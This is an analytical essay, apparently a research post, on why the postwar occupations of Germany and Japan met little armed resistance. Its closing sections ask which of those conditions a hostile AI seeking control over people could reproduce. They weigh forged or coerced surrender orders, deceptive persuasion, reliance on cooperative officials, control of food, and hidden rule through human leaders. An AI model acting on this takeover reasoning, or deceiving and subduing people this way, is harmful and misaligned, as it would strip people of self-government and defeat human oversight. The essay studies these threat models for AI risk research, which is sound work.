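The Soviet zone stayed quiet without aid, a shared enemy or a believable promise of self-rule, and Japan did so without a large foreign force, so none of these conditions was necessary. The remaining conditions are a crushing defeat, an accepted order to stop fighting, and control over weapons and trained men, and all three quiet occupations had them. The holdouts were as badly beaten as anyone in 1945 but had no order they trusted, so defeat alone was probably not enough. But they were soldiers hiding among hostile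 islanders, which makes them a weak guide to what civilians in Tokyo or Hamburg might have done.

Five cases cannot show which of the three remaining conditions mattered most, because in Germany and Japan all three arose within weeks of one another. Occupations in which they arose separately are more informative.

### Edelstein's 24 occupations

Edelstein searched the wars since 1815 for occupations, added those that did not follow a war, and kept only the ones in which the occupier intended from the start to leave. He rated an occupation a success if it protected the occupier's interests, both during the occupation and long afterwards, well enough to justify its cost. Of the 24 he rated, seven were successes, four were mixed and thirteen were failures. He left Bosnia, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq unrated because it was too early to judge them.

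Six of the seven successful occupations began between 1943 and 1945: Italy, western Austria, western Germany, Japan, the Ryukyu Islands south of Japan, and North Korea under the Soviet Union. The seventh was the Allied occupation of France from 1815 to 1818, after Napoleon's defeat.

Edelstein then rated each case on his three conditions.

| Condition | Rating | Occupations | Successes | Mixed | Failures |
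|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population needed help to rebuild | Yes | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| | Partly | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| | No | 13 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Threat to the territory | External, and shared with the occupier | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| | None | 11 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| | Internal | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Credible promise to leave | High | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| | Medium | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| | Low | 12 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

A shared external threat is the condition most strongly associated with success. If the seven successes had been spread at random among the 24 occupations, the chance of six or more falling in the seven threatened territories would have been about 1 in 2,900. But this calculation treats the seven territories as independent cases, and their occupations all began at the end of the same war. The United States was an occupier in six of them. Anything else these occupations had in common, such as the scale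 of the defeat or American wealth in 1945, would produce the same pattern.

Edelstein also found that ambitious occupations did better than limited ones, but the difference depends on six that came at the end of the Second World War. Nine of the 17 occupations that set out to remake a country's politics and economy were at least partly successful, against two of the seven that sought only security. Those six were the only full successes among the ambitious occupations, and without them the proportions are almost the same, at three in eleven and two in seven.

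The eleven failed occupations in which people saw no need for help range from Egypt in 1882 to Lebanon in 1982. They support the view that people who think they can manage without foreign soldiers make an occupation difficult.

### A successful occupation and a quiet one

Edelstein's ratings of occupations as successes or failures are a poor measure of armed resistance. He counts the occupation of the Rhineland after 1918 as a failure because the occupiers quarrelled and Germany became a threat again, although he reports that the population received the troops without hatred. He also counts Soviet rule in eastern Austria as a failure, because Austrian voters rejected communism. He counts the American occupation of the Ryukyus as a success despite popular resistance, most of it passive, over 27 years.

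Hindsight also affects the ratings. A historian who knows that an occupation went well will more easily conclude that the people saw a need for it. Edelstein admits that his ratings are subjective and that his three conditions are both causes and effects of success. He rates the American promise to leave Germany as more credible than the promise to leave Japan, partly because of the founding of the Federal Republic in 1949. In 1945, however, only Japan had terms for the occupiers' withdrawal.

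Edelstein leaves out Soviet rule in Central and Eastern Europe because it had no clear end before 1989. This excludes the Soviet zone of Germany, which was quiet without a shared enemy or a credible promise of withdrawal, and Poland, which was not quiet. He also leaves out the German occupation of France and the Japanese occupation of South-East Asia because those conquerors meant to stay. These choices follow from his definition of occupation, but they exclude some of the best-known resistance movements of the twentieth century. His 2008 book, *Occupational Hazards*, raises the number of cases to 26, which is still too few to separate causes that occurred together.

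### The same surrender in Korea, Indochina and Indonesia

The emperor's order ended the fighting by Japanese forces from Manchuria to Java, but it did not bring peace to the places they had ruled. In *After Hiroshima*, a study of the Allied occupations in the rest of Japan's empire, Spector (2005) finds that by 1948 every state there was either at war with its former colonial ruler or in a civil war.

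Lieutenant General John Hodge landed in southern Korea in September 1945 with part of a corps and almost no information about the country. A left-wing coalition, the Korean People's Republic, already ran local government in many areas. Hodge refused to work through it and set up an American military government with English as its official language. He kept the Japanese administrative offices and police, staffed largely by Koreans who had collaborated with Japan. By early 1946, a poll had found that 49 per cent of Koreans preferred Japanese rule to the American military government. Strikes and rural uprisings followed that autumn.

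In Indochina the Viet Minh, a Communist-led independence movement, had been fighting the French before the surrender. It took over local government as Japanese rule collapsed, and its leader, Ho Chi Minh, declared independence in early September. British forces then landed in the south to disarm the Japanese and help French officials return. They had believed French assurances that people would welcome the colonial government back, but were soon fighting.

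British commanders had the same task in Indonesia, on behalf of the Dutch. The Japanese had organized about 60,000 Indonesians in military and paramilitary units and given some training to at least 200,000 more. After the surrender, nationalists stole, bought or received about 5,000 rifles, 3,000 automatic weapons and 50 tanks. Youth gangs kidnapped and murdered Dutch civilians, Eurasians, Chinese and others they associated with colonial rule.

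Spector attributes these conflicts to the countries' undecided political future. Allied troops had come to disarm the Japanese, which everyone wanted, but they almost always ended up on one side of a dispute over who would govern. His explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Germany's political future was also undecided in 1945, and Germans argued about it without violence.

Korea, Vietnam and Indonesia, unlike Germany and Japan, had movements that already wanted to rule and could recruit, train and arm people. These movements sought independence from a foreign empire, and Japan's defeat had strengthened their cause. In Germany, defeat had discredited the only movement that had planned to fight on. Most people in the three Asian countries also did not think they had lost the war, so they had no defeat to accept.

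Northern Vietnam had the least disorder of the occupations Spector describes. Chinese armies accepted the Japanese surrender there, left the Viet Minh government in place and made money on the black market. They avoided a revolt mainly by not challenging the people who could have led one. MacArthur also left a government in place in Japan, but he could give it orders, while the Chinese generals hardly tried to give orders to the Viet Minh.

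Japanese soldiers in China obeyed orders to fight even after the surrender. The Nationalist government ordered Japanese generals to hold their positions against the Communists until its own troops arrived, and the generals complied. American intelligence officers reported that about 130 men of the Japanese 12th Army had died fighting Communists by late November 1945, more than three months after the emperor's broadcast. The same report described soldiers whose only wish was to go home, yet they fought because their commanders told them to. War-weariness did not keep them from fighting under orders, which makes it more likely that the army stopped in August because of the emperor's order, passed down the same chain of command.

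About 5,000 Japanese soldiers in Indochina disobeyed the order to surrender and joined the Viet Minh or other groups fighting the British and French. Some soldiers would disobey if they found another organization to join and a cause to fight for. Japan itself had no such organization in 1945.

### The Rhineland in 1918 and the Ruhr in 1923

The occupation of the Rhineland after the First World War suggests that a population can stay quiet without having suffered a shattering defeat. About 150,000 Allied soldiers, mostly French, British and American, occupied this part of western Germany after the armistice of November 1918. The armies on the Western Front had fought in France and Belgium, and German cities were still standing.

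Germans mostly did not hate their occupiers. Edelstein quotes the US Army's official history, which found that the hatred came mainly from the conquering armies. He also cites the historian Keith Nelson, who writes that the Americans had expected open hatred and nationalism and met neither. Both accounts describe the American occupation, and the occupier wrote the official history, so they are weaker evidence about the areas under French control.

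Edelstein thinks the Rhinelanders accepted the occupation because the war had destroyed their country and they needed help. They were hungry, but "destroyed" is a strong word for a region that had seen little fighting. If he had rated them as not needing help, his overall pattern would be slightly stronger, with success in five of the six occupations where people needed help and failure in twelve of the fourteen where they didn't. But he would lose his explanation for the calm in the Rhineland.

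Germans did resist the occupation of the Ruhr. French and Belgian troops entered the region in January 1923 to take coal, because Germany had fallen behind on its reparations. The German government told officials, miners and railwaymen not to cooperate and paid those who stopped work. A few nationalists also blew up railway lines. In September a new chancellor, Gustav Stresemann, called off the campaign, which had helped to ruin the currency, and most of the workers stopped resisting.

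Germany suffered no new military defeat between 1918 and 1923, so the extent of defeat cannot explain why Germans cooperated with the occupation of the Rhineland but not with that of the Ruhr. The German government accepted the armistice in 1918, but in 1923 it called for non-cooperation and then withdrew the call. Like the Japanese surrender, this suggests that people take their lead from a government they recognize. But the occupiers' purpose had also changed, from guarding the Rhine to seizing coal, which gave miners a new grievance.

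Even in 1923, with their government's support, the great majority of people in the Ruhr resisted occupation by refusing to work. There was some sabotage, but the resistance fell well short of an insurgency. Germans had therefore endured a foreign army without large-scale armed resistance before 1945, so the destruction of their cities cannot be the whole reason they did so again.

### Soldiers per thousand inhabitants

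Military planners often compare occupations by the number of soldiers per thousand inhabitants. Dobbins and colleagues studied seven operations, found the most American combat deaths where there were the fewest troops, and concluded that an adequate force meets little violent resistance. Iraq was not among the seven, but *A Formula for Iraq*, in The Wilson Quarterly, counted 130,000 American soldiers and 21,000 others there.

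The ratios below assume about 17 million people in the American zone of Germany, 72 million in Japan and 25 million in Iraq.

| Place and date | Foreign soldiers | Soldiers per thousand people | Armed resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| American zone of Germany, May 1945 | 1,622,000 | About 95 | Scattered |
| American zone of Germany, end of 1946 | 200,000 | About 12 | Scattered and declining |
| Japan, end of 1945 | 354,675 | About 5 | Almost none |
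| Japan, from mid-1946 | 150,000 or fewer | About 2 | Almost none |
| Iraq, 2003 | 151,000 | About 6 | Insurgency |

The first German figure is too high, because in May 1945 many of these soldiers were in areas the Americans later handed to the Soviet Union. But no reasonable correction would change the comparison between Japan and Iraq. Iraq had slightly more foreign soldiers relative to its population than Japan had even at the end of 1945.

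In a 2005 monograph on restoring order after conflict, RAND suggested a minimum of ten soldiers per thousand people wherever severe instability was possible, but warned that this would not guarantee success. The Americans had far fewer than that in Japan. Before the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Center of Military History made a much lower estimate for that country, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The Center calculated that an occupation on the scale of Germany and Japan would take 100,000 soldiers in Iraq and 300,000 in Afghanistan. The coalition exceeded the Iraq figure and still faced an insurgency.

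Other planners used a standard of 20 soldiers per thousand inhabitants. In the foreword to McGrath's *Boots on the Ground* (2006), a study of troop numbers in seven past operations, Colonel Timothy Reese writes that this standard rests on questionable assumptions and warns that historical averages cannot guarantee victory.

The ratio's main fault is that it counts only foreigners, which leaves out the Japanese police and ministries. Dobbins and colleagues themselves credit the cooperation of these institutions, along with the country's homogeneity, for making a small force sufficient. Japan needed no foreign police, whereas Iraq, according to The Wilson Quarterly, would have needed 53,000 to match Kosovo's level of protection. McGrath therefore also considers local forces and other substitutes for foreign troops.

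A count of soldiers on the ground also leaves out the threat from the air. Goldstein notes that 462 B-29 bombers flew over Tokyo Bay on the day Japan signed the surrender. People who had lived through the fire raids knew what those aircraft could do. But the Americans also controlled the skies over Iraq, which did not deter the insurgents.

Troop numbers still matter in some circumstances. Spector thinks the Soviets, in northern Korea and Manchuria, were the only occupiers in the former Japanese empire to establish firm control quickly. They had plenty of troops, and they brought hundreds of Soviet Koreans and others to interpret and organize. The Americans and British had too few soldiers and knew too little. A large force is probably most useful where no locals will keep order for the occupier, as in Germany during the first months. It is less useful once a resistance movement has popular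 support.

### Necessary, helpful or merely later

Two conditions look close to necessary for a quiet occupation. The first is that nobody with authority over the likely fighters is telling them to go on, and preferably someone with authority has told them to stop. Germany and Japan met this condition in 1945, as the Rhineland had in 1918. The Ruhr did not meet it in 1923, nor did Iraq in 2003. In Korea, Indochina and Indonesia, the surrender order bound the Japanese but not the local population.

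The other condition for a quiet occupation is that no armed organization with a cause its people still believe in survives the war or forms soon after it. The Viet Minh, the Indonesian nationalists and the Polish and Ukrainian undergrounds were such organizations. Iraq's guerrillas and militias formed quickly from the old regime's networks, religious movements and men with military training. Werwolf had few supplies and little help from German civilians, and Nazism had lost its appeal as a cause to die for, even among people who still thought it a good idea.

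The two conditions overlap, since an army that disbands on orders can no longer become an underground. Control of weapons and trained men is a related condition. The Allies gained it in Germany by taking prisoners, and in Japan the Japanese army largely secured it for them. How the occupier gains control seems to matter less than gaining it before anyone else can use the men and weapons.

Crushing defeat helped keep occupations quiet, and may have been necessary. Goldstein argues that an occupier can transform an unwilling country only after a catastrophic defeat. In Afghanistan, she writes, the Americans fought a limited war that left the Taliban's ties to the rural Pashtun intact, so the society kept its ability to resist. But Poland suffered at least as much as Germany and fought on, and the Rhineland was quiet despite suffering much less. Bosnia and Kosovo had not been crushed either,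 and Dobbins and colleagues count no American combat deaths there after the fighting ended, though many people in both places wanted the foreign troops to protect them.

Enough foreign soldiers in the first months, working local officials, some imported food and an expectation of decent treatment probably made resistance even less likely. Their importance varied by place. The occupation of Japan needed few foreign soldiers because so many local officials were still working. The Soviet Union had enough soldiers in its zone of Germany to manage without treating people decently.

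The Marshall Plan, the Berlin airlift, the rebuilding of Japanese industry and the return of sovereignty came too late to have prevented an insurgency in 1945, but they may explain why occupations that began quietly could last for years. The same is mostly true of Edelstein's shared threat, except for the Germans who feared the Soviet army from the beginning.

The judgement about these later events is the most certain, because a cause cannot come after its effect. It is also fairly certain that aid, mild rule and a credible promise were not necessary, unless repression prevented resistance in the Soviet zone as consent did elsewhere. The case for the two near-necessary conditions is weaker because it rests on about a dozen occupations, and when an organization never forms, there is little evidence of why.

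The least certain question is whether the surrender order or the defeat mattered more. Leaders in Germany and Japan gave the order only after defeat had left them little choice, so it is unclear from either case whether such an order would have worked as well with a less damaged people.

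## Which of these conditions a hostile AI could reproduce

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have asked whether a hostile AI could take power over human societies. A hostile AI is one or more systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend and seek control over people against their will. If it won, the defeated population might keep fighting, as the Allies expected Germans and Japanese might in 1945. This would be a problem for the AI unless it killed everyone or could manage without anyone's cooperation.

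### Killing people, ruling them or pushing them aside

In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes how he and two colleagues studied whether an AI could kill every human being through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They concluded that this would be immensely difficult but not quite impossible. The AI would need to have extinction as its goal, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and be able to carry on without people. The team excluded catastrophes that left survivors, so its results don't show whether an AI could govern them.

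A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to the RAND study, thinks an AI would take control of people before killing them. An AI that controlled a population could kill it later and would be in no hurry.

In a 2020 essay for AI Impacts, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo looked for historical precedents for an AI takeover. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later he took the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about 1,000 men. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with somewhat better technology and diplomacy can occasionally conquer large territories, and that an AI might do the same.

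A commenter objected that smallpox and other diseases were the main reason the Spanish succeeded in the Americas. Kokotajlo first conceded that his lesson might apply only in times of chaos, then withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. Afonso is his best answer, because plague played no part in Afonso's conquests. But Afonso held only ports, and the Spanish faced repeated rebellions in Mexico and Peru. The essay is therefore better evidence that a small force can conquer a people than that the people will not rebel afterward.

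*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and four co-authors, 2025) is a scenario with two endings. In its race ending, an AI uses planning and persuasion to gain influence over the American government while its human opponents lose credibility. Most people have no wish to resist, and their trust grows with every week that passes without treachery. Once the AI has enough robots to replace people, it kills everyone. *AI 2027* presents this as one possible future among many, so the public's calm is a guess about human behaviour rather than evidence of it.

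*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over their societies without any sudden leap in AI or any openly hostile system. A critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), notes that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress, which a war or an economic collapse could interrupt.

These writers argue from trends, war games and sixteenth-century conquests, so any parallel with Germany and Japan in 1945 is an inference from their work.

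### Overwhelming defeat

Germany and Japan lost after years of war that killed millions and burnt their cities. The physician in Hiroshima who called revenge impossible had seen what American weapons could do. A hostile AI would need to defeat many countries as thoroughly, and their people would have to recognize that they had lost.

An AI, however, needs electricity, computer chips and people to maintain the machines, all of which such a war destroys. The Americans could burn Japanese cities without harming their own factories, which were on another continent. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes a scenario in which a hostile AI moves against humans only after it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. Before that point, a devastating war would probably damage the AI as well.

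Without destroying much, a hostile AI might instead convince governments that resistance was hopeless. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants advised the US president after a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so widely. But they were reacting to a scenario RAND had written, and they concluded that the country should prepare with more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan.

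Defeat in 1945 also turned many Germans and Japanese against their own leaders. People attacked by an AI would be more likely to blame the AI, as Poles and Ukrainians blamed the Soviet Union. Some would also blame the companies and governments that had built it. But people angry at a careless government still want to govern themselves, so they would have a reason to keep fighting after a defeat.

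### A surrender order

In both countries, soldiers stopped fighting when leaders they recognized told them to and their officers passed the order on. To reproduce this, a hostile AI would need a leader the soldiers recognized and officers who would pass on the order. It might coerce, deceive or imitate the leader.

A captive leader commands limited obedience. Cortés held the Aztec emperor prisoner and ruled the capital through him, but the inhabitants rebelled while he was still captive. In Peru the Spanish installed Manco Inca as a puppet ruler, but he escaped and led a revolt that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. Hirohito gave the order to surrender before American occupation forces had landed, and his own generals enforced it. An AI that captured a president would probably get less obedience than MacArthur got through the emperor.

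Forgery is harder to judge. Major Hatanaka's forged orders got Imperial Guards to occupy the palace grounds for one night in August 1945. A false order can therefore work for several hours, which might be enough in a fast-moving war.

An occupation lasts for years, however, which gives people time to check whether a surrender order is real. Onoda dismissed a genuine order as a forgery and later insisted on hearing from his old commander in person. If anyone could easily fake a general's voice or face, whole armies might become as distrustful as he was. Human commanders would then struggle to convince their own units that orders were real, which would help an AI while the fighting lasted. But the same distrust would make the fighting harder to end, because soldiers would also doubt a real surrender.

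No leader has authority over everyone with weapons. The Japanese emperor's surrender order did not bind Koreans or Vietnamese, and a hostile AI would face many governments, armies and movements at once.

### Evidence on AI persuasion

An AI without recognized authority might try to talk people out of resisting. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, usually for about 15 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

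| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion, against the control group | Further points gained by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters who returned for coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

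The AI models seem to have won by saying more. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held them to the length and speed of a human writer, they made about 12, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The most worrying result for anyone who fears a deceitful AI is that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and listeners mostly couldn't tell them apart.

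In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the researchers questioned the participants again. Among those who replied, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision. They do not know whether repeated conversations would make the effects last.

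A soldier has to obey a surrender order only once, so a brief effect might be enough to make him surrender. Keeping a population quiet for years would take constant contact. The experiments are weak evidence for either case, because the participants were volunteers discussing policy with strangers, and the most anyone could lose was £1. Persuading someone that a policy is sensible is also much easier than persuading him to hand over his rifle to an enemy. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

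### Cooperative officials

The Americans ruled Japan with few soldiers because Japanese ministries and police did most of the governing, and the Soviet authorities relied on German policemen in their zone of Germany. An AI that still needed people to run ports, farms and prisons would have to find officials willing to serve it.

Cortés found willing helpers among peoples who resented Aztec rule. Kokotajlo imagines a similar case, in which one human faction with AI advisers defeats another and the advisers end up as the real rulers. The AIs would put down rebellions with the help of the humans who obeyed them.

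Officials in 1945 had reasons to cooperate that an AI might not be able to offer. The Allies had promised to withdraw from Japan one day and leave a Japanese government in place, and until then its ministers could delay orders or argue about them. Officials can also refuse to cooperate at all, as many did in the Ruhr in 1923.

Even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can withhold their help. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) warns that a small group controlling AI systems that could do this work would need far fewer people's consent.

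An AI that could do the work itself would not need cooperative officials and would have little reason to keep them fed or safe. A quiet occupation like those of 1945 therefore seems useful to a hostile AI only while it can defeat human armies but still depends on human labour. That period is short in *AI 2027*, but nobody knows how long it would actually last.

### Control of food

The Allies had limited power over food because farmers had their own supplies and people in the cities bought food on the black market. To control the food supply, an AI would need power over harvests, transport and payments in many countries, and hungry people would have the same reasons to smuggle.

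People might come to depend on AI without anyone seizing food. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how AI could take over people's jobs until they can no longer afford basic necessities, even if no AI is hostile. They would depend at first on their own governments, which could tax the new wealth and share it out. In *AI 2027*, American officials placate the public with job training and unemployment insurance.

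Such dependence could be greater than any in the Ruhr. The miners of 1947 got flour because the British needed coal, whereas people whose work nobody needed would gain little by striking. But hunger made Germans protest more in 1947, and people who had lost both their income and their bargaining power might turn to violence because striking was useless.

### A shared enemy

Many western Germans preferred the Americans to the Soviet army, and Edelstein argues that occupiers cannot create an outside threat like the Soviet one where none exists. To reproduce this condition, an AI would need people to fear something else more than they feared the AI.

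Rivalry between states might reproduce one of these conditions. In *AI 2027*, the American government concentrates on winning an AI race with China and would rather extend its lead than negotiate a treaty. Officials in the story also worry that a rogue AI might escape and ally with a foreign adversary for protection. Cortés likewise found his most important allies in a city that was already thinking of rebelling against the Aztecs.

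An AI that attacked openly could unite countries that had been rivals, but first they would have to agree on who had attacked them. In the RAND exercise that Smith and colleagues describe, participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. While it was unclear who was responsible, an AI could benefit from existing hostilities between countries. The Soviet zone stayed quiet under repression without a shared enemy, so an AI might not need one.

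### A promise to leave

The Japanese had some reason to believe the Allies' promise to withdraw, because American voters wanted the soldiers home and Moscow would have exploited a broken promise.

A hostile AI would have no voters and no home country to return to. If it meant to keep control, it would be a conqueror, like Germany in wartime France, rather than an occupier in Edelstein's sense. It would have reason to keep a promise if it needed human workers, or if other AI systems or surviving human governments were strong enough to punish it for breaking its word, but both reasons could disappear as it grew stronger. According to Kokotajlo, the conquistadors were good at judging when they could get away with breaking their word. Once they had won in Mexico, they broke their treaties with their local allies.

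People would also find it hard to learn what the AI intended. *AI 2027* describes companies that write down the goals and rules they want a model to follow but cannot check whether training has instilled them. People could judge the AI's intentions only by its conduct, which would be poor evidence if it was behaving well only until it no longer needed them.

But Germans in 1945 did not rise up, even though they had no promise of withdrawal and expected a long occupation. Their daily life was less terrible than they had feared. An AI could promise food and safety instead of departure, and people could see each day whether it delivered them. The lack of a believable promise to leave is therefore a weaker obstacle for an AI than it first seems.

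### Rule through human leaders

An AI that governed through human leaders could do without most of these conditions, because people would not know they had lost anything. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American government stays in office, but the AI has enough influence over it that a shutdown is very unlikely. Holdouts would have no surrender to reject, and guerrillas would have no foreign soldiers to attack.

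*AI-enabled coups*, by Davidson and colleagues, warns that a few people could use AI to seize control. One reader commented that these people would make it very easy for the AI to take power for itself, because they would have to trust it with the seizure of power and could not easily use other humans to keep it in check.

Local officials, such as those on the German denazification tribunals, absorbed some of the anger at the occupiers after 1945. But Germans and Japanese knew that foreign armies held final authority, so neither country is a precedent for a hidden ruler. Ruling through local leaders also does not always prevent resistance. For example, Poles took up arms against a Polish government because they believed Moscow controlled it. An AI ruling through humans would have to hide its role for years or make people indifferent to it.

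### Occupiers who gained from recovery

The occupiers of 1945 wanted something from the people they governed. Western governments also had to answer to voters and newspapers at home, which limited how long they could behave harshly. As Germany and Japan recovered, they became allies and trading partners, which gave the Americans reasons to treat the population better. A hostile AI that could do without people would face no comparable restraint.

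The Soviet zone is the closer comparison to rule by a hostile AI, because its rulers answered to no voters and arrested people arbitrarily. It still stayed quiet, which suggests that a hostile AI would not have to be kind to avoid an insurgency. But even the Soviet government wanted Germans to work in its mines and factories. Germans who could not bear its rule could also leave for the western zones, which would not be possible if an AI controlled every country.

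Most people who surrendered in 1945 expected to live, and most did. On the eastern front, where soldiers expected Soviet captivity, two German army groups fought on after their High Command had surrendered. People who believed that an AI meant to kill them would have a stronger reason to fight on, even if their leaders ordered them to surrender.
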